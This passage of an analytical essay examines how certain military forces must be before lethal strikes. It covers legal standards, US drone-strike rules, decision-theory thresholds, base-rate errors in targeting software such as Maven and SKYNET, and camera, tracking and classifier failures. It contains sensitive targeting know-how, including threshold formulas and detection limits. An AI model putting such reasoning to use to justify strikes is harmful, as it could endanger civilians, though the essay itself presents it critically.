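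Above that minimum, the certainty Haque demands depends on what would happen if the attacker held back. He imagines a soldier who sees three armed men. If they are not threatening anyone at the moment, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking. He may attack with less certainty if he thinks they are about to attack roughly three people, and with the minimum if he thinks they are about to attack a much larger group. A reasonable belief might be enough to strike an insurgent leader if the attacker cannot delay to identify him with more certainty, while striking a clerk in the same group might require near certainty.

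Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque's approach brings ideas from outside the law into it. They have a point about the steepness of his scale, which no state has adopted. But the law already treats mistakenly attacking a civilian differently from mistakenly sparing a legitimate target, because article 50 resolves doubt in favour of sparing the person.

They themselves argue that no single threshold can fit every attack, because the acceptable doubt depends on the value of the target. They weigh what the attacker stands to gain, discounted by the chance that the identification is wrong, against the harm of hitting a protected person, discounted by the chance that the identification is right. An attack that disrupts enemy command during a battle may be lawful despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification", while the same doubt about an ordinary fighter might rule the attack out. They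 compare this to proportionality, in which a large military advantage can justify more civilian harm. They call their ideas tentative and warn against applying the formula mechanically.

It is dangerous to weigh a target's value when deciding whether the target is lawful. Proportionality concerns bystanders, and it applies once the attacker has found a lawful target. The inequality also lets importance make up for doubt about whether the target is lawful, so a commander could use it to justify killing a man who is probably a civilian if the person he might be is important enough. Adding a fixed minimum level of certainty, such as Haque's, would rule out the worst cases and still let the required certainty vary with context above that minimum.

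Most of these disagreements shrink when the strike is planned and the target is a named man far from the fighting. Merriam's scale, Corn's highest level and Haque's test for a suspect who poses no immediate threat all require strong evidence. Schmitt and Schauss could accept much weaker evidence, but only for a target of great value, and their factors still include what the strike would achieve.

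### The presidential rules since 2013

American presidents have set policy conditions beyond what the law requires. The table compares four sets of rules and marks which parts the government has published.

| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty about civilians | Who approves | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | Near certainty that the target is present (published) | Near certainty of no harm to noncombatants (published) | Head of the nominating agency if the other principals agree and the President has notice; otherwise the President (published) | President may approve departures for fleeting opportunities and extraordinary cases (published) |
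| 2017, Trump | Reasonable certainty that the target is present (reported; passage redacted) | Near certainty (published); reasonable certainty for adult men in some countries (reported) | Official at the level stated in the operating principles; President in certain cases (published) | President may suspend or modify the limits for an operation or area (reported) |
| 2022, Biden | Near certainty (inferred from an official's comparison with Obama's rules) | Near certainty (same inference) | President, for each named individual (published) | "Variance" for lethal force against any other target (published) |
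| 2025, Trump | 2017 framework restored; any change in Hegseth's directive unknown | 2017 framework restored; any change in Hegseth's directive unknown | Commanders, without case-by-case approval from Washington (reported; Hegseth confirmed the change) | Directive unpublished |

The 2013 rules are the fullest public text, but they are unclear about what must be nearly certain. In the opening pages, the White House required near certainty that the individual "is in fact the lawful target" and is at the place of the strike. The list of conditions for an operation requires only near certainty that an identified "high-value terrorist" is present. Just Security read the rules in this narrower way, as setting no standard for whether the man belonged on the target list. The sentence in the opening pages could support the opposite reading, though it may mean only that the man on the screen must be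 the man officials approved. Before adding a name to the target list, senior officials had to ask whether they could conclude "with confidence" that the man met the policy's standard, taking account of credible information that cast doubt on it. That standard was a continuing, imminent threat to Americans rather than membership of a group.

Each approval had some protection against haste. An agency head could not delegate the decision, and the President had to make it if the target was an American. Officials also had to review every approved name each year. But the exceptions were wide. An agency could ask the President to approve a one-off plan if an unexpected opportunity arose, and even the near-certainty conditions applied to such plans only "absent extraordinary circumstances". The President could also approve a lawful strike outside the policy, such as one against someone who threatened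 another country's people. Every exception still required a legal review.

These conditions covered only places outside "areas of active hostilities", a phrase that the Obama administration never defined. The ACLU, which sued for the release of the 2017 rules, took it to mean Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya at various times in *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*. The 2017 rules have no such limit. The ACLU opposes the whole programme, but its account gives section numbers that readers can check against the released text. Section 2C repeats the near-certainty rule for civilians but limits it to the information and means of verification "reasonably available". The ACLU believes that the lower standard for the target's presence appears in section 2B, which officials redacted.

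According to the journalist Charlie Savage, whom the ACLU cites, Biden's officials discovered that in some countries their predecessors had required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only reasonable certainty for civilian men. If Haddan's cousin were in the passenger seat, the crew could tolerate more doubt about harming him than about harming his sister. This matters for identification because being a man of fighting age is weak evidence of being a fighter, and a lower standard for all such men treats it as stronger evidence.

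President Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office. A senior defence official later described his policies to CBS News as carbon copies of those from Obama's second term. The table's entry of near certainty for 2022 is an inference from that description. The policies were not identical, as the column on approvals shows.

The 2025 change is the hardest to assess. Hegseth confirmed the CBS News story with one word, "Correct", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025) gave a second account from unnamed officials. Neither outlet published his directive to Africa Command, and CBS News could not determine whether other commands had received it. One official said that a lower threshold for strikes raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths, but it is unclear from the account whether this threshold concerns the evidence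 required or the rank of the person approving the strike. The military's current general targeting doctrine is also unavailable to the public. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Joint Staff revised it in April 2026 without releasing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

When American or partner forces are in imminent danger, a regional command can typically authorise a defensive strike without approval from the executive branch. Africa Command described several strikes on al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, as "collective self-defense" in early 2025. How officials classify a strike can therefore determine whether the stricter approval process applies.

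An older set of conditions controlled certainty by specifying the evidence required. For strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, commanders had to confirm through two independent forms of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved group, and have no contradictory intelligence, according to a leaked study described by CBS News. An inspector can check whether a file contains two independent sources more easily than whether an official was "nearly certain". But the inspector must also check that the sources are really independent, because two reports that depend on the same phone number will share any error in it.

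### Writing the standard as a number

No president has attached a percentage to near certainty. Decision theory offers a simple way to calculate one if somebody is willing to state how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the crew have identified a lawful target correctly. Let L be the loss from killing somebody who is not a lawful target, and M the loss from letting a real target go. If the crew strike, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If they hold fire, they lose a real target with probability p, and the expected loss is p × M. Striking has the smaller expected loss when

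(1 − p) × L < p × M.

Adding p × L to both sides gives L < p × (L + M), and dividing by L + M gives the rule:

**strike only if p > L / (L + M).**

If a wrongful killing and a missed target are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is Corn's "more likely than not". The threshold rises to 80% if a wrongful killing counts four times as much as a missed target, 95% if it counts nineteen times as much, and 99% if it counts ninety-nine times as much. Two officials might both call 95% and 99% "near certainty", but an official who insists on 99% gives a wrongful killing more than five times as much weight relative to a missed target than one who accepts 95%.

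For a strike on a person, Schmitt and Schauss's inequality reduces to nearly the same rule. One side multiplies the value of the intended effect by the probability of a correct identification, the chance that the weapon kills, and the "nexus", which is how far the death would produce the effect. The other side multiplies the value of the unintended harm by the probability of a mistaken identification and the chance that the weapon kills. A missile is about as likely to kill its target whether he is Haddan or his cousin, so that chance cancels out. L is then the value of the unintended harm, and M is the value of the effect multiplied by the nexus.

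The nexus can change the required certainty considerably. If a wrongful death counts four times as much as the full benefit of stopping the group's bomb-making, the threshold is 80%. If the group could soon replace Haddan, and his death would bring only a quarter of that benefit, M is a quarter as large and the threshold rises to about 94%. A commander who looked only at Haddan's importance to the group would demand too little certainty.

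### What the formula leaves out

The law sets no ratio between L and M. Treaties and manuals list considerations without assigning them weights, and a commander who adopted a 95% threshold could not claim that meeting it made a strike lawful. The ratio is also easy to manipulate. An official who counts every person whom Haddan's future bombs might kill could set M at ten times L, which would lower the threshold to about 9%. The crew would then be free to kill a man who was almost certainly the cousin, even though the arithmetic was correct. Haque's moral asymmetry guards against this because, on his view, the deaths that Haddan may cause later do not offset, one for one, a death that the crew cause now.

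The formula also covers only two choices, striking now or abandoning the attack. The duty to take precautions may require the crew to wait, even when striking now has a lower expected loss than abandoning the attack. Let L be 19 and M be 1, and suppose the crew are 96% sure that the driver is Haddan. Striking now has an expected loss of 0.04 × 19, or 0.76, and abandoning the attack has an expected loss of 0.96, so the formula favours a strike. But suppose the driver will step out at the market in twenty minutes, which will show whether he is Haddan, and there is a 10% chance that the crew lose him on the way. The expected loss from waiting is 0.96 × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. Waiting is therefore much the best option, even though the crew's certainty is already above the 95% threshold.

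The option of capture also affects how certain an attacker must be, because soldiers who seize the cousin by mistake can let him go. The 2013 rules called for capture instead of killing where feasible, and required officials to check after an unscreened capture that they had the correct individual.

The formula also leaves out the harm that a correct strike can do. A missile that kills Haddan outside the house may also kill the children next door, and the commander has to consider them separately under proportionality. In addition, p has to be the probability that every fact that makes the man a lawful target is true. If analysts are 97% sure that the folder is right about Haddan's role and 97% sure that he is the man in the pickup, and the possible errors are independent, the probability that both are true is about 94%, which is below a 95% threshold. Software that reports only the quality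 of the match would show 97%.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, which is Haque's point about weight. An analyst might reach the same 95% estimate from one clear photograph or from a month of consistent surveillance. A new fact could change the estimate far more if it is based on the photograph, which is a reason to keep looking if there is time.

The probability must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of identifications scored at 95% should prove right. If only 80% do, a commander who considers a wrongful killing nineteen times as bad as a missed target is approving strikes that make sense only if it is at most four times as bad.

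## What an error rate says about one identification

The rule for when to strike depends on the probability that a particular man is a lawful target. Developers and test offices usually report how a program performs over many people, for example that it finds 90% of targets or wrongly flags 1% of other people. A commander can't put either number into the rule. To calculate the probability for one man from these numbers, the commander also needs the base rate, which is the share of real targets among the people examined.

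### The measures

Suppose a program monitors a district and flags some people as targets. Its false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of non-targets it flags. Its miss rate is the share of targets it fails to flag, so a program with a 10% miss rate detects 90% of targets. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are targets.

A crew looking at a man because the program flagged him need the positive predictive value. The other two measures depend on already knowing whether he is a target, which the crew don't. A laboratory can measure a false positive rate on people it knows to be harmless, but it cannot measure the predictive value for Haddan's district, because that depends on how many targets live there.

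Many programs also give each flag a confidence score. A program can be good at ranking people from most to least suspicious and still be badly calibrated. For example, the flags it scores at 90% might be right only 70% of the time.

The false positive and miss rates both depend on the threshold, the score at which the program is set to flag someone. A lower threshold catches more targets and more innocent people. A miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and face recognition researchers normally report both. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, they usually fix the rate of false matches, often at 0.01% or lower, and then report how many genuine matches the software accepts. Most publicly known military figures lack one of the two numbers.

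### Ten thousand people and fifty targets

A program examines 10,000 people in Haddan's district, 50 of whom are lawful targets. It detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Everyone else | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 145 | about 9,855 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 145 flagged people, or 31%, are targets. Someone who took "detects 90% of targets" to mean that 90% of flagged people are targets would expect about 130. The program performs as advertised, but the district has 199 other people for every target, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about 100 false identifications, more than twice the number of targets flagged.

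"Accurate" is an even worse guide. The program is right about roughly 9,895 of the 10,000 people, so its developer could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.5% accurate. A program that is right about 90% of targets and 90% of everyone else could be called 90% accurate, yet it would flag 45 targets and 995 other people, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

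In general, with d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate,

**positive predictive value = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).**

Here that is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995), or 31%. For a flag alone to meet a 95% threshold, the program could raise only two or three false alarms among the 9,950 other people while flagging 45 targets. Its false positive rate would have to be about 0.024%, or one in 4,200, which is roughly a fortieth of the rate in the example.

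The base rate is usually the number analysts know least about. The figure of 50 targets is invented, and a real targeting staff would have to estimate it from the same patchy intelligence that made them want the program. With the same software, about 4% of the flags are correct if the district holds 5 targets, and 83% are correct if it holds 500.

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, relays an argument for why the Pentagon might accept weaker recognition in the western Pacific than in a city. In wartime, the argument goes, civilian ships would have had time to leave a defined box of sea, so nearly everything still in it would be hostile. Most flags would then be correct even if the program were poor. Suppose the box contains 90 hostile ships and 10 civilian ones, and the program detects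 90% of the hostile ships but also flags half of the civilian ones. It flags 81 hostile ships and 5 civilian ones, so 94% of its flags are correct. Yet each civilian ship that stayed behind has an even chance of being flagged. The predictive value measures how often the attacker's identifications are correct, and it can be high even when the false positive rate, which measures the danger to an innocent person who happens to be there, is very bad.

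The base rate is lowest when software searches a crowd for one man. If cameras compare 10,000 faces with Haddan's at the same error rates, they will flag about 100 strangers and probably Haddan, so a given match has less than a 1% chance of being him. The base rate is much higher for the crew above the walled house, because ordinary intelligence work has already cut the candidates to two. If Haddan drives the pickup four mornings out of five and the cousin drives it on the fifth, a face match at the same error rates would raise the probability that the driver is Haddan from 80% to 99.7%.

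But that calculation uses a false positive rate averaged over strangers, and the cousin looks like Haddan. If the program mistakes the cousin for Haddan 30% of the time, a match raises the probability only to 92%. The crew need the false positive rate for the people who might plausibly be in the pickup instead of Haddan, and a test on thousands of unrelated faces will not provide it.

### A second check

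One way to reduce false alarms is to check again. Suppose a second program with the same error rates examines the 145 flagged people, using evidence unrelated to the first program's. It flags 90% of the 45 targets, which is about 41, and 1% of the 100 or so others, which is one person. About 98% of the people both programs flag are targets. The second check is so effective because the first has already raised the base rate. Nearly one in three of the people it examines is a target, compared with one in 200 at the start. But requiring both programs to flag a person means missing nine or ten of the 50 targets instead of five.

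Now suppose that both programs rely on the same phone records. If the first program flags a shopkeeper because he speaks to several fighters every week, the second is quite likely to flag him for the same calls. If half of the false alarms recur this way, about 50 innocent people remain on the list with the 41 targets, so only 45% of the people on it are targets. The commander would see two confirmations next to each name in either case, and could not tell from the confirmations which percentage applied.

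Even a small overlap between the two checks' errors lowers the predictive value considerably. To keep it at 95%, no more than about two of the 100 false alarms can survive the second check, and one survives even if the checks are fully independent. Two programs from different companies may have learned from the same labelled images, and an analyst who reviews a flag by looking at the same blurred frame is relying on the same evidence as the first program. Combining different kinds of checks is more promising, such as a face match followed by a source in the town who knows both men.

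### Published recognition figures

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives one of the earliest public figures for American targeting software. It cites Defense One, a news outlet, for the claim that Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in late 2017. The figure is now old, and "accuracy" could have meant almost any of the measures above.

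The best-known comparison with human performance concerns tanks. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) repeat figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in falling snow, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. Toh and Ayoub don't give the date of the test or the number of images, or say whether the soldiers saw the same images as the software.

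These appear to be detection rates, reported without false alarm rates. They suggest that soldiers found more of the tanks, but a commander would also need the false alarm rates to judge whose identification to trust. Among 10,000 vehicles that include 50 tanks, if soldiers detect 84% of the tanks and mistake 1% of the other vehicles for tanks, 30% of their tank identifications are correct. If software detects only 60% of the tanks but mistakes just 0.1% of the other vehicles for tanks, 75% of its tank identifications are correct. These false alarm rates are made up, and the real ones could favour either soldiers or software. A test on tanks, which have a distinctive shape, also reveals little about picking out a man in ordinary clothes.

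The problem with snow may have been the software's training as much as poor visibility. Manson recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans' algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that staff gathered more satellite images and had the software retrained overnight. The 30% figure may therefore describe a version the military replaced long ago. She also reports that, in drone video from Afghanistan, the software began to detect people whom human screeners had missed. This is some evidence of a lower miss rate, but not of fewer false alarms.

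An Air Force trial is the clearest public example of bad calibration. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that developers first gave an experimental recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. They then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, estimated that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own scores put its chance of being right at 90%. He blamed the training data.

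Toh and Ayoub, who date the test to 2021, say the program correctly detected missile threats only 25% of the time, but Simpson's remark doesn't establish that. A program that is "accurate" a quarter of the time may have found a quarter of the missiles, or a quarter of the things it flagged may have been missiles, and these problems would need different fixes. The calibration problem is serious either way, because striking when the true chance of a correct identification is 25% makes sense only if the commander thinks missing a target is at least three times as bad as a wrongful killing.

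The most detailed public results for software that picks out people are also the oldest. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which the US National Security Agency described a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The program scanned about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan for people who travelled and used their phones as known couriers did, rather than following calls from known suspects.

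The analysts had seven known couriers to learn from. They held back one at a time, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the one held back. Their first method compared each phone with an average of the couriers. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A second method, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut that to 0.18%. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

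Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that the 0.18% false alarm rate would produce about 99,000 false positives among 55 million phones. The 0.008% rate, which few recognition programs could match, would still produce about 4,400. If there were 100 couriers among the 55 million, the program would find 50 of them, and about 1% of its flags would be correct at the lower rate. With 1,000 couriers, 10% would be correct.

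The rates are also uncertain. A program that finds four of seven couriers could have a true detection rate between about 18% and 90%, at 95% confidence. The slides don't make clear whether the 100,000 random phones used for training were different from the 100,000 used for testing. If they were the same, the program was tested on data it had been trained on, and its false alarm rate on new phones would probably be higher. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the statistician Patrick Ball, who called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program.

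Another result encouraged the analysts. In the version of the slides that the ACLU has posted, the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random selection would have included fewer than one. This shows that the program was picking up something, but the agency monitored those phones because it suspected their owners, so the result measures agreement with earlier suspicions, which could be wrong. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore apparently belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide about him includes his number in a government database of terrorism suspects. Toh and Ayoub consider him misidentified and attribute the error to his regular reporting trips to areas with known terrorist activity.

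The slides don't fully support Privacy International's headline. They describe an experiment in finding phones, and they don't show that anyone ordered a strike because of a score. Popular Science cautioned that the agency might since have refined the program or dropped it. The slides are still valuable because they show the error rates, the size of the test and the size of the population together, which outsiders can rarely see.

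More recent results on long-range face recognition come from research rather than military operations. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, runs a programme called BRIAR to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, or from towers and drones at steep angles. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, calls identification from aerial footage very challenging "even for humans". In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) built FarSight, a system that combines a person's face, body shape and way of walking. They tested it on BRIAR's recordings, which include people filmed from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones at altitudes of up to 400 metres. A person's eyes in these images can be as little as 15 pixels apart.

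In one test, the software had to decide whether two sets of images showed the same person. At a setting that wrongly accepts one pair in 1,000, FarSight accepted genuine pairs 34.1 percentage points more often than the team's earlier system. A second test assumed that the person on camera was already on the list, and counted a success if his name was among the first 20 candidates; the gain was 17.8%. That kind of test can't show how well the software tells Haddan from the cousin, who isn't on a list. A third test included people who weren't on the list and set the software to give false matches for 1% of them. Liu and colleagues report 34.3% fewer errors in this test.

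These gains are large, but they compare FarSight with its predecessor and don't by themselves show how often FarSight is right. The setting that falsely matches 1% of the people who aren't on the list has the same false positive rate as the worked example, which produced about 100 false alarms in one district. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, researchers report performance on visa photographs and police mugshots at a false match rate of about one in a million. The one-in-1,000 rate in FarSight's first test is a thousand times higher.

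No recognition rate for Maven measured in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor, declined to comment on how the system had performed in the 2026 war with Iran. Manson gives only a qualitative account, reporting that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the attack drones the Pentagon is developing, and that in 2025 the Maven algorithms adapted for these drones could recognise a Chinese destroyer "sometimes". Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the head of the agency that then ran much of Maven, as claiming that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, even if 99% of the recommendations were correct, ten an hour would be wrong.

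### How many tests a claim needs

A developer who claims an error rate below 1% has to show that a good test result was not luck. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. That is still 37% after 100 trials, so 100 trials without an error are weak evidence. The probability first drops below 5% at 299 trials, which is why statisticians say that 299 trials without an error support a rate below 1% "at 95% confidence". Supporting a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without an error. As a rule of thumb, n trials without an error support a rate below 3/n.

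The 95% confidence level means that a program with a true error rate of 1% or more would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. It is not the probability that the next identification is right, which also depends on the base rate.

These numbers are minimums because they assume the program makes no errors. If it makes one, the developer needs 473 trials to support the same claim of 1%. In Haddan's district, where a flag meets the 95% threshold only if the false positive rate is no more than about 0.024%, the developer would need to test about 12,600 non-targets without a false alarm. Using two checks doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to show that they are independent. Two independent programs that each wrongly flag 1% of non-targets should both flag the same non-target once in 10,000 cases, and it takes about 30,000 trials with no joint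 false alarms to support a rate below that.

Those trials have to be independent. A minute of video contains well over a thousand frames, but if they all show one man walking down a road, they are much closer to one trial than to a thousand. A similar problem affects tests on faces. One version of the BRIAR test contains 615 people, according to *TransFIRA+* (2026), a paper on predicting which images software will be able to recognise. Those people form nearly 189,000 pairs, which would be plenty for measuring a false match rate of one in 1,000 if the pairs were independent. But each person appears in 614 of the pairs, and a few people with common-looking features could account for many of the false matches.

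A test result also describes only the version of the software that was tested. When staff retrain software overnight, as Manson describes in Ukraine, they may well improve it, but the earlier results may not hold for the new version. Testing the new version on thousands of stored images costs much less than repeating a field trial with aircraft and live sensors, so the developers of fast-changing software will be tempted to rely on stored images alone.

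The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office covers 268 systems. They also report that some industry leaders want the department to let established vendors certify their own testing. The Brennan Center opposes much of the current policy, but the concern about self-certification applies regardless of its politics. The buyer needs to know how many trials there were, how many the developer discarded and who chose the cases, and a vendor with a contract at stake has reasons to present each of these favorably.

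### Why a good trial may not predict a real strike

Even a large and honest trial measures performance only on its own cases. The simplest difference from real use is the mix of people, which changes the predictive value even if the error rates stay the same. If testers use 500 targets and 500 other people, the program from the worked example will flag 450 targets and 5 others, and 99% of its flags will be correct. In the district, only 31% of the same program's flags are correct at the same setting.

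The error rates may not carry over to Haddan's case either. *TransFIRA+* notes that the people in the BRIAR recordings are volunteers who gave their consent. They presumably had little reason to hide from the camera. Each also had good reference images, because the programme filmed its volunteers indoors from several viewpoints under controlled conditions, as Liu and colleagues describe. Haddan's folder might contain one old photograph taken at a wedding. He may also have grown a beard, and he knows that drones are looking for him. In the Air Force trial, performance fell sharply when only the sensor's angle and the number of missiles changed.

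*TransFIRA+* found that modern software could still recognise people in many BRIAR frames that looked badly degraded, so a crew cannot assume that software will fail whenever an image looks poor to them. Neither the crew's impression nor an error rate measured elsewhere is a reliable substitute for testing the software in conditions like the ones they face.

### Errors that never reach the record

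Correcting these estimates later by counting how often real strikes hit the wrong people requires ground truth, a reliable answer about who each person was. Testers have it because they chose the cases. It can be hard to get after a strike because the person may be dead, the attacker may have no access to the site, and the main evidence that he was a fighter may be the same intelligence that led to the strike.

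A case from Syria shows how an error can remain unresolved. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, helicopters fired on a vehicle near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

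Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over whether the men inside were lawful targets. Anyone calculating Maven's error rate from the military's findings would not count the strike as an error, but if Barakat's account is true, it was a false positive that killed two people. One disputed case is not enough to estimate how common such errors are.

Shabibi, writing for The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars, concludes there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That is a fair challenge to officials who claim it did, but it doesn't establish that Maven made targeting worse. The rise in civilian deaths in his headline doesn't establish that either, because the number and location of strikes can change at the same time as the software.

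Unacknowledged deaths can make the recorded error rate much too low. Suppose 20 of 100 strikes kill a person wrongly identified as a target, and investigators acknowledge one such error in ten. The official record then shows two errors, a rate of 2% instead of 20%. After 10,000 strikes, the recorded rate would still be about 2%, but its margin of error would be narrower and more misleading.

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House reported in April 2026 that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, and claimed that all were legitimate military targets. Thirteen thousand independent strikes without an error would support an error rate below about 0.023%, or one strike in 4,300. But news organisations documented destroyed civilian sites. One strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed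 more than 170 people, most of them students. The *New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that a continuing investigation had found the United States responsible. Critics blamed overreliance on AI, but the school's destruction alone doesn't establish that, since the mistake could have come from an old map or a human planner.

To find out, investigators would have to record what the software recommended and what people did with it. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm does not address the role of AI. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also describes the Pentagon's cuts to civilian-protection work. Those cuts removed some of the people who would have investigated.

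Misses are even harder to count than false alarms. In the worked example, nobody has a reason to investigate the 9,855 people whom the program did not flag, and the five targets among them are discovered only if they act. A military that judged the program by its known failures could easily notice a missed bomber but overlook the labourers whom the program had wrongly flagged.

Captures offer better evidence than strikes because captors can fingerprint a living man, question him and hear from people who know him. A force could record its software's identification before each capture and compare it with what the captors learn, gradually building a set of real cases with known answers. But the error rate for strikes might be quite different from the rate for captures. The 2013 rules preferred capture wherever it was feasible, so crews would tend to kill people whom nobody could reach on the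 ground.

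## How sensors, algorithms and people misidentify a target

Misidentifications have different causes that need different remedies, but an error rate does not show how the errors happen. For example, a better lens will not help a crew that can already see a man clearly but has mistaken him for the target.

### What the camera records

A drone camera five kilometres from Haddan's house, zoomed in to a one-degree field of view, would show an area about 87 metres wide. If the picture were 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel would cover nearly seven centimetres. A man's shoulders would be about seven pixels wide, and a rifle held sideways would be some 15 pixels long. But the rifle's barrel, like the handle of a shovel, would be thinner than one pixel and would blur into the background.

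In the 1950s John Johnson, an engineer working for the US Army, measured how much detail observers need to identify an object, counting pairs of light and dark lines across its narrowest side. To succeed half the time, they needed about one pair to notice that something was there, four to recognise what type of thing it was, and more than six to tell one model of tank from another. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair, so recognising a type takes about eight pixels. The man at the house spans just under eight, although his walk would show that he is a person. Telling him from his cousin takes far more detail than telling two models of tank apart.

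The crew can zoom in to a field of view a fifth of a degree wide, where each pixel covers less than a centimetre and a half. But the picture is then only 17 metres wide, and the children next door may be outside it. Drone crews compare this to looking through a drinking straw. With one camera, they have to choose between seeing the man clearly and seeing the people near him.

The camera's angle also matters, because height is one of the best signs that a figure is a child. Seen from the side, a man of 1.75 metres and a child of 1.2 metres differ by 55 centimetres. A camera looking down at 60 degrees records half that difference, about four pixels at the wider setting, and a camera directly overhead records none. Early or late in the day, long shadows can make the difference visible again.

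Cloud and dust can block the view of an ordinary camera. An infrared camera works in the dark because it records heat, but it does not record colour, so a woman's red dress can look the same as a man's grey coat. Around dawn and dusk, people and objects may be close to the temperature of the ground behind them, which makes them almost invisible in the image. A roof, tree or wall hides people whatever the camera's resolution.

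People and software work from the same pixels, so these limits apply to both. Software can pick out a faint shape that a tired analyst overlooks, but it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. Some image-sharpening programs fill in missing detail with what is typical of similar pictures, so an analyst may be studying a rifle barrel that the program made up.

### When the scene differs from the training data

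A recognition program learns by adjusting its internal settings until it correctly labels many thousands of example images. It can use any pattern that separates the examples, including accidental ones. If most of the training pictures of armed men come from mountains and most of those of unarmed men come from towns, rocky ground may make the program more likely to label a man as armed. The developers won't notice if their test pictures have the same pattern. The program fails when it is used over an armed man in a town or an unarmed shepherd in the mountains. The Air Force's missile-recognition program failed in a similar way when its developers changed the sensor and the viewing angle.

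Objects that were missing from training cause a different failure. Many classifiers have to divide 100% of their confidence among the labels they know. Suppose that a program knows three labels, "rifle", "shovel" and "nothing in hand", and gives a length of irrigation pipe raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual method raises the constant e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

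**confidence in "rifle" = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 94%.**

The program was not trained on images of pipes, so its 94% score for "rifle" means only that a pipe looks much more like a rifle than like either of the other two labels. Developers can add an "unknown" label or a test for unfamiliar images. Both help, but developers have to guess what unfamiliar things will look like.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. The label "fighters loading explosives" on a video records what an analyst believed, which is harder to check than whether a picture shows a rifle. If the men were actually loading water, the program learns to identify that as loading explosives.

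### Losing one person and following another

After a crew identifies Haddan, they still have to keep track of him as he moves. Tracking software usually detects everyone in each video frame, predicts from each person's speed and direction where he will be in the next one, and gives his label to the nearest detection that looks similar. This works well on an empty road, but if Haddan walks under a market awning with the baker and two other men in pale tunics, the software may label the baker as Haddan when they come out.

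Such a switch is hard to notice because the same coloured box with the same name keeps moving across the screen. The risk accumulates each time the man disappears from view. If the chance of a switch is 2% each time, the chance that the box is still on Haddan after ten disappearances is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A safer design ends the track at every gap and requires someone to identify the man again. Human observers also mistake another man for the target when they look away or change shifts.

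### Phones, voices and cars

Phone records can place a handset near a mast and list the numbers it called, but they don't show who was holding it. To find Haddan through his phone, analysts first have to tie the number to him, perhaps through a contact who gave it to them last autumn. Then they have to establish that he hasn't lent the phone to someone, sold it or left it at home. Finally they need the phone's position, and an estimate based on masts can be wrong by hundreds of metres.

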